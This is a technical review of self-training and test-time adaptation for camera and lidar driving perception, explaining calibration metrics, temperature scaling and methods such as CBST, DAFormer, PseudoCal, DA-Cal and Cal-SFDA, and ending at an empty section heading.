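# Test-time adaptation and self-training in driving perception, and their effect on calibration

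## Driving perception, changed conditions and the meaning of calibration

Driving perception is the part of an automated vehicle's software that uses camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the drivable surface is, what objects are on it, and how far away those objects are. Neural networks do most of this work. Engineers train them on hand-labelled recordings, and the networks tend to lose accuracy when the vehicle drives in conditions that those recordings lack, such as snow, an unfamiliar city or a different lidar sensor.

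Labelling new recordings for every new condition is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often adapt the model without labels, by training it further on its own predictions for the new recordings. This often raises accuracy, but it can also raise the model's confidence in wrong predictions, and the rest of the vehicle's software is unlikely to catch a mistake that has a high confidence score. Calibration is the agreement between the model's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct.

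### What the models output

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. For each pixel, it computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest one, which is the confidence score. The usual accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union of a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes, so a rare class such as "rider" counts as much as "road", which may fill a third of the image.

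An object detector outputs a list. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection under changed conditions, write the output for an image $x$ as

$$f(x) = \{(b_i, c_i, s_i)\}_{i=1}^{N(x)}$$

where $b_i$ is a box around an object, $c_i$ its class, $s_i$ its confidence score and $N(x)$ the number of detections, which varies from image to image. Lidar detectors produce the same kind of list, with boxes placed in the space around the vehicle.

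Later stages of the driving software depend on these scores. The simplest use is a threshold. The system discards boxes that score below it and passes the rest to the tracker, which links detections from successive frames into paths. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines each newly measured position with the predicted one and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the detector understates the uncertainty of a position, the filter follows a bad measurement too closely. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, built a lidar detector that outputs uncertainties for its boxes so that tracking and motion planning could use them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether an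 obstacle is present. That fallback works only if the network's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

### Source data, target data and two moments for adapting

Source data are the labelled recordings on which the model is first trained, and the source model is the model after that training. Target data are the unlabelled recordings from the new conditions. In the usual setting, which *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes for segmentation, source and target data share the same classes but differ in how the images look. Deshmukh and colleagues also count changes in how often each class occurs (one city has more pedestrians than another) and in the layout and scale of scenes as differences between the two.

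Adaptation without labels needs a substitute for them, such as pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as correct labels. A pseudo-label is "hard" if it names one class and "soft" if it keeps the full set of probabilities. Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels, usually in repeated rounds and before deployment. Before deployment, engineers can still test the adapted model on a small labelled sample and discard it if it has become worse.

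Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the same unlabelled inputs it has to make predictions for. When a car drives into fog, for example, the model's parameters change as the foggy frames come in. Continual test-time adaptation keeps updating the model through a sequence of conditions, such as fog, then night, then rain, without returning to the source model. Because the frames have no labels, a harmful update can go unnoticed, and the wrong predictions it causes can feed into the next update.

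Most experiments on these methods use a few public datasets. Li and colleagues give the image counts for the first three.

| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| GTA5 | 24,966 synthetic street images from a video game, with a class label for every pixel |
| Cityscapes | Street images from European cities in clear weather, 2,975 for training and 500 for validation |
| ACDC | Real street images in fog, night, rain and snow: 1,600 for training, 406 for validation, 2,000 for testing |
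| KITTI | Camera and lidar recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany |
| nuScenes | Camera, lidar and radar recordings from Boston and Singapore |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Camera and lidar recordings from Waymo's test vehicles in several US cities |
| BDD100K | 100,000 dashboard-camera clips from the United States, in varied weather and at all hours |

Researchers name an experiment by its source dataset, followed by its target dataset. GTA5-to-Cityscapes tests adaptation from synthetic to real images, and Cityscapes-to-ACDC tests adaptation from clear to bad weather.

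### From class scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier or segmentation model produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z^{(j)})}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k p^{(k)}$$

The softmax function converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 for road, pavement and grass into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that 84% of pixels given a road score of 0.84 are road.

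Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{(k)} \log p^{(k)}$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The road pixel above has an entropy of 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Several adaptation methods use entropy as their training signal because it needs no label. Predictions with low entropy are right more often, on average, than those with high entropy, but a confident prediction can still be wrong.

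### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. With finite data one has to group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it.

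The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

Two older scores avoid bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both compare the predicted probabilities directly with the true class $y_i$ of each input:

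$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i^{(y_i)}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p_i^{(k)} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. NLL punishes confident errors hard: a pixel whose true class received probability 0.05 adds 3.0 to the sum, and one whose true class received 0.001 adds 6.9.

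None of these metrics is sufficient alone. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 metrics and lists seven weaknesses of ECE. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies gets a perfect ECE but is useless. Measured ECE also falls as the number of data points grows, even if the model stays the same. NLL and the Brier score do reflect accuracy, but they mix it with calibration, so a better score may come from either.

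Studies also calculate their scores differently. Li and colleagues balance theirs across classes, because otherwise the many easy pixels of road and sky would dominate. Other studies average over images or use a different number of bins. Some versions of the Brier score divide by the number of classes. An ECE of 0.06 in one study and 0.20 in another may reflect differences in calculation more than differences between the models, so only comparisons within a study are safe.

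Networks can be overconfident before any adaptation. Guo and colleagues found that LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, was nearly calibrated on a 100-class image benchmark, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.5%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by pushing the probabilities closer to one. However, Lane cites findings that some recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated, and that a network's structure affects calibration more than its size does.

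### Accuracy up, calibration down

Take 1,000 pixels from a foggy image and suppose, for simplicity, that confidence takes only two values at a time.

| | Pixels | Confidence | Accuracy | Correct pixels | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 600 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 480 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.090 |
| | 400 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| After adaptation | 900 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 702 | 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171 |
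| | 100 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 48 | 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017 |

Accuracy rises from 72% to 75%, but ECE also rises, from 0.11 to about 0.19. Total errors fall from 280 to 250, while errors with a confidence of 0.95 or more rise from 120 to 198. A planner that accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.9 now acts on more wrong pixels than before, although the adaptation would look like a success if only accuracy were reported.

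The bin-free scores worsen along with ECE here. When only the top class is scored, with 1 for a correct pixel and 0 for a wrong one, the mean squared error of the confidence rises from 0.207 to 0.215 and the log loss from 0.66 to 0.79. These numbers are invented, and accuracy and calibration need not move in opposite directions. In Li and colleagues' Cityscapes-to-ACDC experiments, self-training before deployment with a method called DAFormer lowered the class-balanced ECE from 0.327 to 0.228, but the adapted model remained badly overconfident.

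### Temperature scaling and what happens to it in bad weather

The standard repair leaves the network alone and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature $T > 0$, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z^{(k)}/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z^{(j)}/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T = 2$, the confidence of the road pixel from earlier drops from 0.84 to 0.63, and its entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91. Dividing the logits by a positive number cannot change their order, so road remains the top class and accuracy stays the same. Practitioners choose $T$ by minimizing NLL on labelled images held out from training. For the 110-layer network, this reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

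Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out images and the later test images come from the same distribution. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the distributions differ. They trained five segmentation models on Cityscapes, averaged the models' probabilities and fitted a temperature on 50 clear images. They then applied that temperature, without refitting it, to images they had degraded with noise, blur, excess brightness, heavy compression or artificial fog.

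| Test images | ECE without correction | ECE with the clear-weather temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Mild corruption | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Strong corruption | 0.087 | 0.062 |

The correction still helps under strong corruption, but it removes less than a third of the error, compared with three quarters on clean images. Li and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in real bad weather, which is a harder test than artificial fog. A temperature fitted on source data reduced the ECE of DAFormer on ACDC from 0.228 to 0.202.

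More flexible calibrators can damage the segmentation. Kirscher and colleagues also fitted calibrators that mix the class scores with one another, which can change a pixel's top class. One of them, Dirichlet calibration, cut the Dice score (a measure of overlap similar to mIoU) on clean Cityscapes images from 78.1 to 64.8. Another relabelled about 5% of pixels on clean images and 11% under strong corruption. Part of the problem is that adding the same constant to all of a pixel's logits changes the output of some calibrators, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In real segmentation outputs, this constant varies from place to place. Removing the dependence on it improved NLL on Cityscapes from 0.404 to about 0.33 for one such calibrator, but that calibrator still damaged the segmentation. Kirscher and colleagues also built flexible calibrators that cannot change the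 top class. These kept the Dice score intact, but the single temperature still had the lower ECE under strong corruption.

### Why detectors are harder

For a pixel, "correct" has one meaning. A box can have the right class and sit half a metre off. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) counts a detection as correct, $m = 1$, if its class matches the labelled object and the intersection over union of the two boxes exceeds a chosen value $\gamma$. A detector is then calibrated if

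$$P(m = 1 \mid \hat{s} = s) = s \quad \text{for all } s \in [0,1]$$

Measured calibration depends on the choice of $\gamma$. A box with an overlap of 0.6 is correct at $\gamma = 0.5$ and wrong at $\gamma = 0.7$, so the same scores can look calibrated at the lower threshold and overconfident at the higher one. *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes a competing definition, in which the score must match the quality of both the class and the position.

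Missed objects cause a deeper problem because they have no score. As *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains, detector calibration therefore replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. Suppose ten pedestrians are in view and the detector reports four boxes, each with a score of 0.75, of which three are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated even though it has missed seven pedestrians. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) shows how misses could, in theory, be included by treating every location that the detector passed over as a prediction with confidence 0. However, adjusting scores cannot restore a box that the detector never proposed, and Deshmukh and colleagues regard the loss of such candidate boxes in new conditions as a limit on what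 later stages can recover.

An object's position in the image also affects how well its confidence score is calibrated. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced a detection ECE that bins predictions by box location and size as well as by confidence, and found larger errors near the edges of the image. A detector that outputs position uncertainties needs a separate check that its 90% intervals contain the true position 90% of the time. Feng and colleagues applied both checks to their lidar detector. During training, its position estimates kept improving while the calibration of their uncertainties began to worsen.

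They also applied a temperature fitted on KITTI to nuScenes, which lowered the average ECE there from 0.218 to 0.126. Fitting the temperature on just 1% of the nuScenes data lowered it to 0.078, and a more flexible correction fitted on the same 1% lowered it to 0.030. A few labels from the new conditions thus reduced calibration error more than a full calibration set from the old ones, which is a problem for methods designed to work without target labels.

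In practice, these issues affect the choice of score threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, left a camera detector unchanged and chose its threshold on clear daytime BDD100K images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Separate night-time thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use.

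## Self-training for camera segmentation, from 2013

Self-training for street scenes grew out of work on image classifiers that had few labelled examples. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed adding the entropy of a classifier's predictions on unlabelled examples to its training loss, so that training would favour confident predictions. Their proposal relies on the cluster assumption that examples of one class lie close together, so the boundary between classes should run through a region with few examples. Dong-Hyun Lee's simpler method of 2013 trains the classifier on hard pseudo-labels, which are the classes it predicts for the unlabelled images. This pushes the probability of the predicted class towards one and the entropy towards zero. *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats self-training as a form of entropy minimization.

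The same group had applied the idea to street scenes in 2018 as class-balanced self-training (CBST). Most researchers at the time used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish source images from target images using the segmentation model's internal features, while the segmentation model learns to make those features indistinguishable. Self-training has since become the dominant approach, according to *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025).

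### The training loop

In the GTA5-to-Cityscapes experiments of Zou and colleagues, the loop runs as follows.

1. Train the source model on the labelled video-game images.
2. Run it on all the unlabelled Cityscapes training images and record the top class and its confidence for every pixel.
3. For each class, rank the pixels predicted as that class by confidence. Keep the top 20% as hard pseudo-labels and ignore the rest.
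4. Train the model for two more passes on the labelled source images and the pseudo-labelled target pixels together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model and raise the share by five percentage points. The experiments used three rounds.

The loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_{s}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_s^{(k)} \log p(k \mid x_s; w) \; - \; \sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{y}_t^{(k)} \log p(k \mid x_t; w)$$

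where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ runs over source pixels with true labels $y_s$, and $t$ runs over target pixels with pseudo-labels $\hat{y}_t$. Both sums are cross-entropies, which means that they have the same form as NLL. An ignored pixel has $\hat{y}_t = 0$ for every class and drops out of the sum.

The selection in step 3 amounts to a separate confidence threshold $\lambda_k$ for each class. A pixel receives the label $k$ if the ratio $p(k)/\lambda_k$ is higher for $k$ than for any other class and exceeds one. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 for road and 0.40 for bicycle. A pixel with probabilities of 0.50 for road and 0.45 for bicycle has ratios of 0.53 and 1.13, so it is labeled bicycle in the next round of training even though the model gave road a higher probability.

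With the DeepLabv2 network, this loop raised mean intersection over union (mIoU) on Cityscapes from 33.8 to 45.9. Intersection over union rose from 71.3 to 91.8 for road and from 19.2 to 53.5 for sidewalk, but fell from 57.6 to 53.1 for people.

### How a wrong label reinforces itself

The effect of a pseudo-label on a single pixel follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy. With respect to the logits $z$, it is

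$$\nabla_z \, \ell = p - y$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the label. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, by $y - p$ times the step size. If $y$ is a hard label, the logit of the labelled class always rises and all the others fall. The true class does not appear in the formula.

If a model choosing between road and sidewalk gives a sidewalk pixel a road probability of 0.60, the pixel's pseudo-label is road. The gradient is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 for the road logit and 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 for the sidewalk logit, so a step of size one raises the road logit by 0.40 and lowers the sidewalk logit by 0.40. The gap between them grows from 0.41 to 1.21, raising the road probability to 0.77. A second step with the same label raises it to 0.84.

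| Steps | Probability of road, trained on the pseudo-label "road" | Probability of road, trained on the true label "sidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

One step on the true label would have corrected the prediction. Four steps on the pseudo-label turn a low-confidence error into a high-confidence one, and the model labels the pixel as road again in the next round. Minimizing entropy directly, which requires no label, also pushes this pixel towards road.

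In a real network, training changes weights that all pixels share, so a wrong label also affects other pixels that look similar. If a patch of grey sidewalk paving is labelled road, the model becomes more likely to predict road for the same paving in other images. Those predictions then become further wrong labels, which is called error accumulation. Shared weights can also correct errors, because if most of the similar-looking pixels have the right label, they outweigh the wrong ones. The labelled source images also help, because they keep training the model on correctly labelled sidewalk. Self-training usually raises accuracy because right labels outnumber wrong ones for most classes.

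Hard pseudo-labels can harm calibration even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose 100 pixels look identical to the network, and 60 of them are road and 40 sidewalk. A calibrated model gives each one a road probability of 0.60. The hard pseudo-label is road for all 100, so training drives their confidence towards 1.00. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 60% and the calibration error rises from 0 towards 0.40.

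### Thresholds and rare classes

Self-training methods usually discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold to protect against wrong ones. This works to the extent that errors have low confidence. Errors above the threshold stay in the training set, and these confident errors do the most harm in a vehicle. The threshold also removes pixels that the model labels correctly but with low confidence, which leaves fewer correct labels to counteract the remaining errors.

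The number of errors that remain depends on the class. Zou and colleagues measured the average confidence of correct and incorrect pixels after the first round of CBST. Averaged over the classes, it was 85.5% for correct pixels and 71.6% for incorrect ones, so a threshold would remove more errors than correct predictions. But pixels correctly classified as "train" averaged 59.5%, while those wrongly classified as "train" averaged 76.7%, so raising the threshold for that class would tend to remove the correct labels first.

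Class imbalance adds to the problem. If one threshold applies to all classes, frequent classes such as road supply most of the pseudo-labels, because the model is usually more confident about them. *Re-Distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) shows this mismatch on Cityscapes, where the mix of classes among the pseudo-labels differed from the mix among the true labels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-SFDA*, give the extreme case: with a threshold of 0.5, a rare class whose confidence never exceeds 0.4 gets no pseudo-labels at all, and the model never learns it from the target data. Its pixels can still receive the label of a more common class. (In object detection, an object that falls below the threshold usually becomes background.)

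CBST's separate thresholds guarantee every class its share of labels but do not make those labels correct. For "train", a large share of the top 20% by confidence were probably wrong.

### Limiting the confidence

Zou and colleagues added a penalty on confidence to the loop in 2019. Their best version measures how far each prediction is from a uniform distribution over all classes and adds that distance, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the loss. The loss for a pseudo-labelled pixel is then lowest at

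$$p^{*(k)} = \frac{y^{(k)} + \alpha/K}{1 + \alpha}$$

With the 19 classes of Cityscapes and the weight of 0.1 used in the experiments, this gives 0.914 for the labelled class, so training stops raising the model's confidence in that class at about 91%. The same result follows from replacing each hard label with one that assigns 91.4% to the labelled class and divides the rest equally among the others.

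Another version softens the pseudo-labels by applying a temperature to the model's probabilities. The group used a temperature of 0.25, which makes the labels softer than hard labels but still sharper than the model's own output. If both classes have the same threshold, the sidewalk pixel with a road probability of 0.60 gets a label that is 0.84 road and 0.16 sidewalk. Training on this label still wrongly raises the pixel's road probability, but by less than a hard label would.

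| Method | mIoU | Average confidence, correct pixels | Average confidence, wrong pixels | Correctly labelled "train" | Wrongly labelled "train" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBST | 45.9 | 85.5% | 71.6% | 59.5% | 76.7% |
| With penalty on confidence | 47.1 | 84.5% | 66.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| With softened labels | 45.9 | 85.3% | 68.4% | 76.4% | 63.4% |

The penalty lowered confidence by five points on wrong pixels and by only one on correct ones, and it brought the score for people back up to 57.7. Softened labels restored the proper order for "train" but did not improve mIoU. Both methods apply the same limit everywhere, with no information about which pseudo-labels are wrong. The difference between right and wrong pixels arises indirectly, because wrong predictions are easier to change when the model is less confident in them. The group did not report ECE, so these figures show that confidence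 separated right from wrong better, but not how well calibrated it was. *Uncertainty-aware self-training with expectation maximization basis transformation* (2024) still describes overconfidence as common to most self-training algorithms.

### Teachers, students and mixed images

From 2021 on, the leading methods dropped the separate rounds and produced fresh pseudo-labels at every training step. They use two copies of the model. The teacher labels a target image, the student trains on that label and on a labelled source image, and the teacher's weights $\phi$ then move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

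$$\phi \leftarrow \gamma \phi + (1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, for example, each step moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way toward the student's. This averaging smooths out the student's brief errors. An error that persists for thousands of steps eventually reaches the teacher, after which the teacher's labels contain it too.

The main advances came from three methods. DACS (2021) cuts objects out of a labelled source image and pastes them into a target image, so each mixed image has true labels for the pasted pixels and pseudo-labels for the rest. DAFormer (2022) replaces the older convolutional network with a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of an image to one another. MIC (2023) hides patches of the target image from the student and trains it to predict the classes of the hidden pixels from their surroundings, using the teacher's predictions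 for the complete image as labels.

On GTA5-to-Cityscapes, Li and colleagues report mIoU scores of 51.9 for DACS, 68.3 for DAFormer and 75.5 for MIC. Some of DAFormer's gain over DACS comes from its stronger network rather than better pseudo-labels.

The student's loss also gives more weight to target images or pixels on which the teacher is confident. This is a gradual version of the threshold, and it has the same weakness, since confident errors get a high weight.

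### What self-training did to calibration

For years, researchers judged these methods almost entirely by mIoU. In February 2026, Li and colleagues measured the calibration of several of them, along with unadapted source models and models trained on target labels. The table gives the ECE.

| Experiment | Method | Without adaptation | After self-training | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
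| GTA5-to-Cityscapes | DACS | 0.294 | 0.229 | 0.093 |
| | DAFormer | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| | MIC | 0.181 | 0.104 | 0.059 |
| Cityscapes-to-ACDC | DACS | 0.443 | 0.325 | 0.184 |
| | DAFormer | 0.327 | 0.228 | 0.126 |
| | MIC | 0.258 | 0.189 | 0.088 |

Self-training improved calibration in every row, but ECE was still about twice as high as with training on target labels. The bin-free scores show the same pattern. On GTA5-to-Cityscapes, DAFormer lowered NLL from 1.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on target labels.

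The improvement is probably due to accuracy rising more than confidence, even though hard labels only ever raise confidence in the gradient argument. The source models were already badly overconfident, and confidence cannot go above one, so correcting many predictions narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The remaining gap consists largely of errors that self-training did not correct and made more confident.

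Two features of these experiments limit how far the result extends. First, the labelled source images stay in the training loss throughout, so every update includes some true labels, which a model adapting inside a vehicle usually doesn't have. Second, the scores are class-balanced, and these run much higher than scores from studies that count every pixel equally.

### PseudoCal: fitting a temperature without labels

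The simplest way to reduce the remaining overconfidence would be to fit a temperature on the target data, but this requires labels. One might try to use the pseudo-labels instead. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, show why this fails. They split the quantity that temperature scaling minimizes into two parts:

$$\frac{N_c}{N}\,\overline{\text{NLL}}_{\text{correct}}(T) + \frac{N_w}{N}\,\overline{\text{NLL}}_{\text{wrong}}(T)$$

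where $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions among $N$. Correct predictions favour a low temperature, which sharpens the probabilities, and wrong predictions favour a high one. If the model's own predictions serve as labels, every prediction counts as correct, $N_w$ is zero and the best temperature approaches zero. All confidences then go to one.

The measurements match this. In one test, a classifier adapted from photographs to clip art had an accuracy of 53.0% and an uncorrected ECE of 9.8%. Fitting the temperature to raw pseudo-labels raised the ECE to 47.0%, the model's entire error rate, because unopposed self-reinforcement makes the model certain of every prediction. Removing the less confident pseudo-labels first hardly helped, with an ECE of 45.4%.

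PseudoCal creates artificial images on which the model can be wrong. It blends two target images that have different pseudo-labels, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and gives the blend the pseudo-label of the dominant image. It then runs the model on the blends and fits a single temperature to the results. Under the cluster assumption, an image far from the boundary between classes should keep its prediction when blended and count as correct, while one near the boundary is likely to change its prediction and count as wrong. The share of changed predictions therefore serves as a proxy for the unknown share of errors. In the clip-art test, this method reduced the ECE to 1.5%.

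The predictions for a blend and its dominant image were both right or both wrong in only 61% to 66% of cases, so the method depends on blends and real images having similar overall proportions of correct predictions. Hu and colleagues warn that PseudoCal can raise the ECE if it was already low, and that it may fail if the pseudo-labels are little better than chance.

Results on street scenes were mixed. Hu and colleagues tested source models that had not been adapted, with Cityscapes as the target.

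| Correction | Source GTA5 | Source SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.079 | 0.231 |
| Temperature fitted on source data | 0.046 | 0.192 |
| Average of several models | 0.027 | 0.208 |
| PseudoCal | 0.057 | 0.160 |
| Temperature fitted on target labels | 0.005 | 0.045 |

PseudoCal was the best label-free correction on SYNTHIA, another set of synthetic street images, but it did worse than both alternatives on GTA5. Hu and colleagues count every pixel equally, which helps explain why their uncorrected ECE of 0.079 for GTA5 is far below the 0.294 that Li and colleagues found for a source model with the same type of backbone, ResNet-101.

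### Hard labels against soft labels

Hard labels discard the model's uncertainty, which soft labels might preserve. Li and colleagues compared the two by training DAFormer on GTA5-to-Cityscapes with different kinds of pseudo-label.

| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 0.126 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 0.086 |
| Hard and soft together | 68.6 | 0.105 |
| Soft, after correction by DA-Cal | 67.5 | 0.068 |
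| Hard, plus soft after correction by DA-Cal | 69.4 | 0.058 |

Soft labels reduced the ECE by about a third but lowered mIoU by seven points (first two rows).

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to miscalibration. They argue that soft and hard labels provide the same training signal, on average, if the model is perfectly calibrated, so a large difference in results proves miscalibration. But this equivalence holds for hard labels drawn at random according to the probabilities, while self-training always takes the most probable class. In the earlier example of 100 identical pixels, random drawing would label about 60 as road and 40 as sidewalk, and training would leave the confidence at 0.60. Choosing the top class labels all 100 as road, so soft and hard labels provide different training signals even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

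Soft labels also give weak results because of the gradient $p - y$. If the teacher's probabilities serve as $y$ and the student's output $p$ is already close to them, the gradient is close to zero and the model learns little. Hard labels always give a nonzero gradient, which helps when the label is right but does harm when it is wrong. Still, correcting the soft labels raised accuracy from 61.3 to 67.5, recovering most of the loss, which supports Li and colleagues' point that the quality of the probabilities matters.

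### DA-Cal's temperature map

DA-Cal makes that correction with a small additional network that takes the image and the segmentation model's logits and assigns a separate temperature to each pixel. Because there are no target labels to train this network on, Li and colleagues judge its temperatures by whether the resulting soft labels improve the segmentation model.

In each training step, a temporary copy of the student first takes one gradient step on soft labels that the temperature network has corrected. The copy's loss is then measured on an image that combines parts of a source image, with true labels, and parts of a target image, with hard pseudo-labels. The temperature network's weights change in the direction that would have lowered this loss. Finally, the real student trains on both the hard labels and the corrected soft labels, using a different mixed image. The two mixed images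 use different classes taken from the source image, so that the temperature network cannot do well just by fitting one combination. Using the same classes in both raised the ECE from 0.058 to 0.064.

The learned temperature maps follow visible features of the scene. After adaptation to ACDC, temperatures were low on the road and high on distant structures and partly hidden objects. On GTA5-to-Cityscapes, they were high along the edges of vehicles, poles and pedestrians, and on surfaces whose synthetic texture differs from the real one. A single temperature would apply the same correction to all these areas. The image provides useful information, since a version of the network that received only the logits had an ECE of 0.079.

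For DAFormer, DA-Cal had the lowest ECE of all the corrections that Li and colleagues tested.

| Correction to DAFormer | GTA5-to-Cityscapes | Cityscapes-to-ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.228 |
| Temperature fitted on source data | 0.103 | 0.202 |
| Average of three models | 0.091 | 0.177 |
| PseudoCal | 0.082 | 0.176 |
| DA-Cal | 0.058 | 0.122 |
| Model trained on target labels | 0.063 | 0.126 |

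DA-Cal does slightly better than a model trained on target labels, but that model received no correction of its own and still had the better NLL on GTA5-to-Cityscapes (0.58 against 0.63). An ECE of 0.122 in bad weather is also still a large error for a system that has to rely on its confidence scores.

The method is somewhat circular, because the score in the second part depends partly on the model's own hard pseudo-labels. If the model is confidently wrong about a type of surface, a temperature that preserves the mistake can score well. The true labels in the source parts of the image counteract this, so the result again depends on source data. DA-Cal also raises DAFormer's training time from 16.2 to 22.5 hours and its memory use by 37%. One variant, with an ECE of 0.060, builds the temperatures into the training loss, so the finished model needs no extra computation on the road.

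### Self-training without the source data

Source data may be unavailable for reasons of privacy or storage. Self-training then has no true labels, and its results can be very different. For GTA5-to-Cityscapes, Wang and colleagues list an mIoU of 23.4 for plain pseudo-labelling without source data, compared with 37.4 for their own source model without adaptation. They took the pseudo-labelling result from an earlier study, so the starting models may have differed, but the class scores show a collapse. Road scored 83.2, higher than the source model's 65.9, while sidewalk, fence, rider, train and bicycle all scored 0.0. This looks like the worked example on a large scale, with the common class absorbing its neighbour. Selecting the more reliable pseudo-labels raised mIoU to 32.5, still below the source model, with sidewalk at 0.8.

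Cal-SFDA, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses estimated calibration to decide which pseudo-labels to trust. During training on the source data, it adds a smooth approximation of ECE to the loss. It then trains a small network to predict the ECE of each source image from the segmentation model's internal features. On the target data, where the true ECE is unknown, this network supplies an estimate, and the method scales down the confidence of every pixel accordingly:

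$$P = (1 - \widehat{\text{ECE}}) \cdot p$$

In an image with an estimated ECE of 0.30, a pixel's confidence of 0.90 is thus reduced to 0.63, making the pixel less likely to become a pseudo-label. The method uses these adjusted values to set a threshold for each class that admits about the top 15%. The ECE estimate comes from a network trained only on source images, so it may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

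Cal-SFDA avoided the collapse and reached an mIoU of 48.1, with sidewalk at 48.4. On SYNTHIA-to-Cityscapes, intermediate versions had an ECE between 0.161 and 0.178. The final version, which added a different form of the pseudo-label loss, raised mIoU over 16 classes from 40.5 to 43.0 but raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.223. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. It is unclear whether the final model was worse calibrated than the source model, because they give the source model's ECE as 0.187 in one comparison and 0.230 in another.

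They also chose among saved versions of the adapted model without target labels, by picking the one whose predictions had the lowest entropy. In their test, it was also the most accurate. This method is risky in general, because a collapsed model that confidently predicts road everywhere would also have low entropy.

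## Entropy minimization at test time, from 2020

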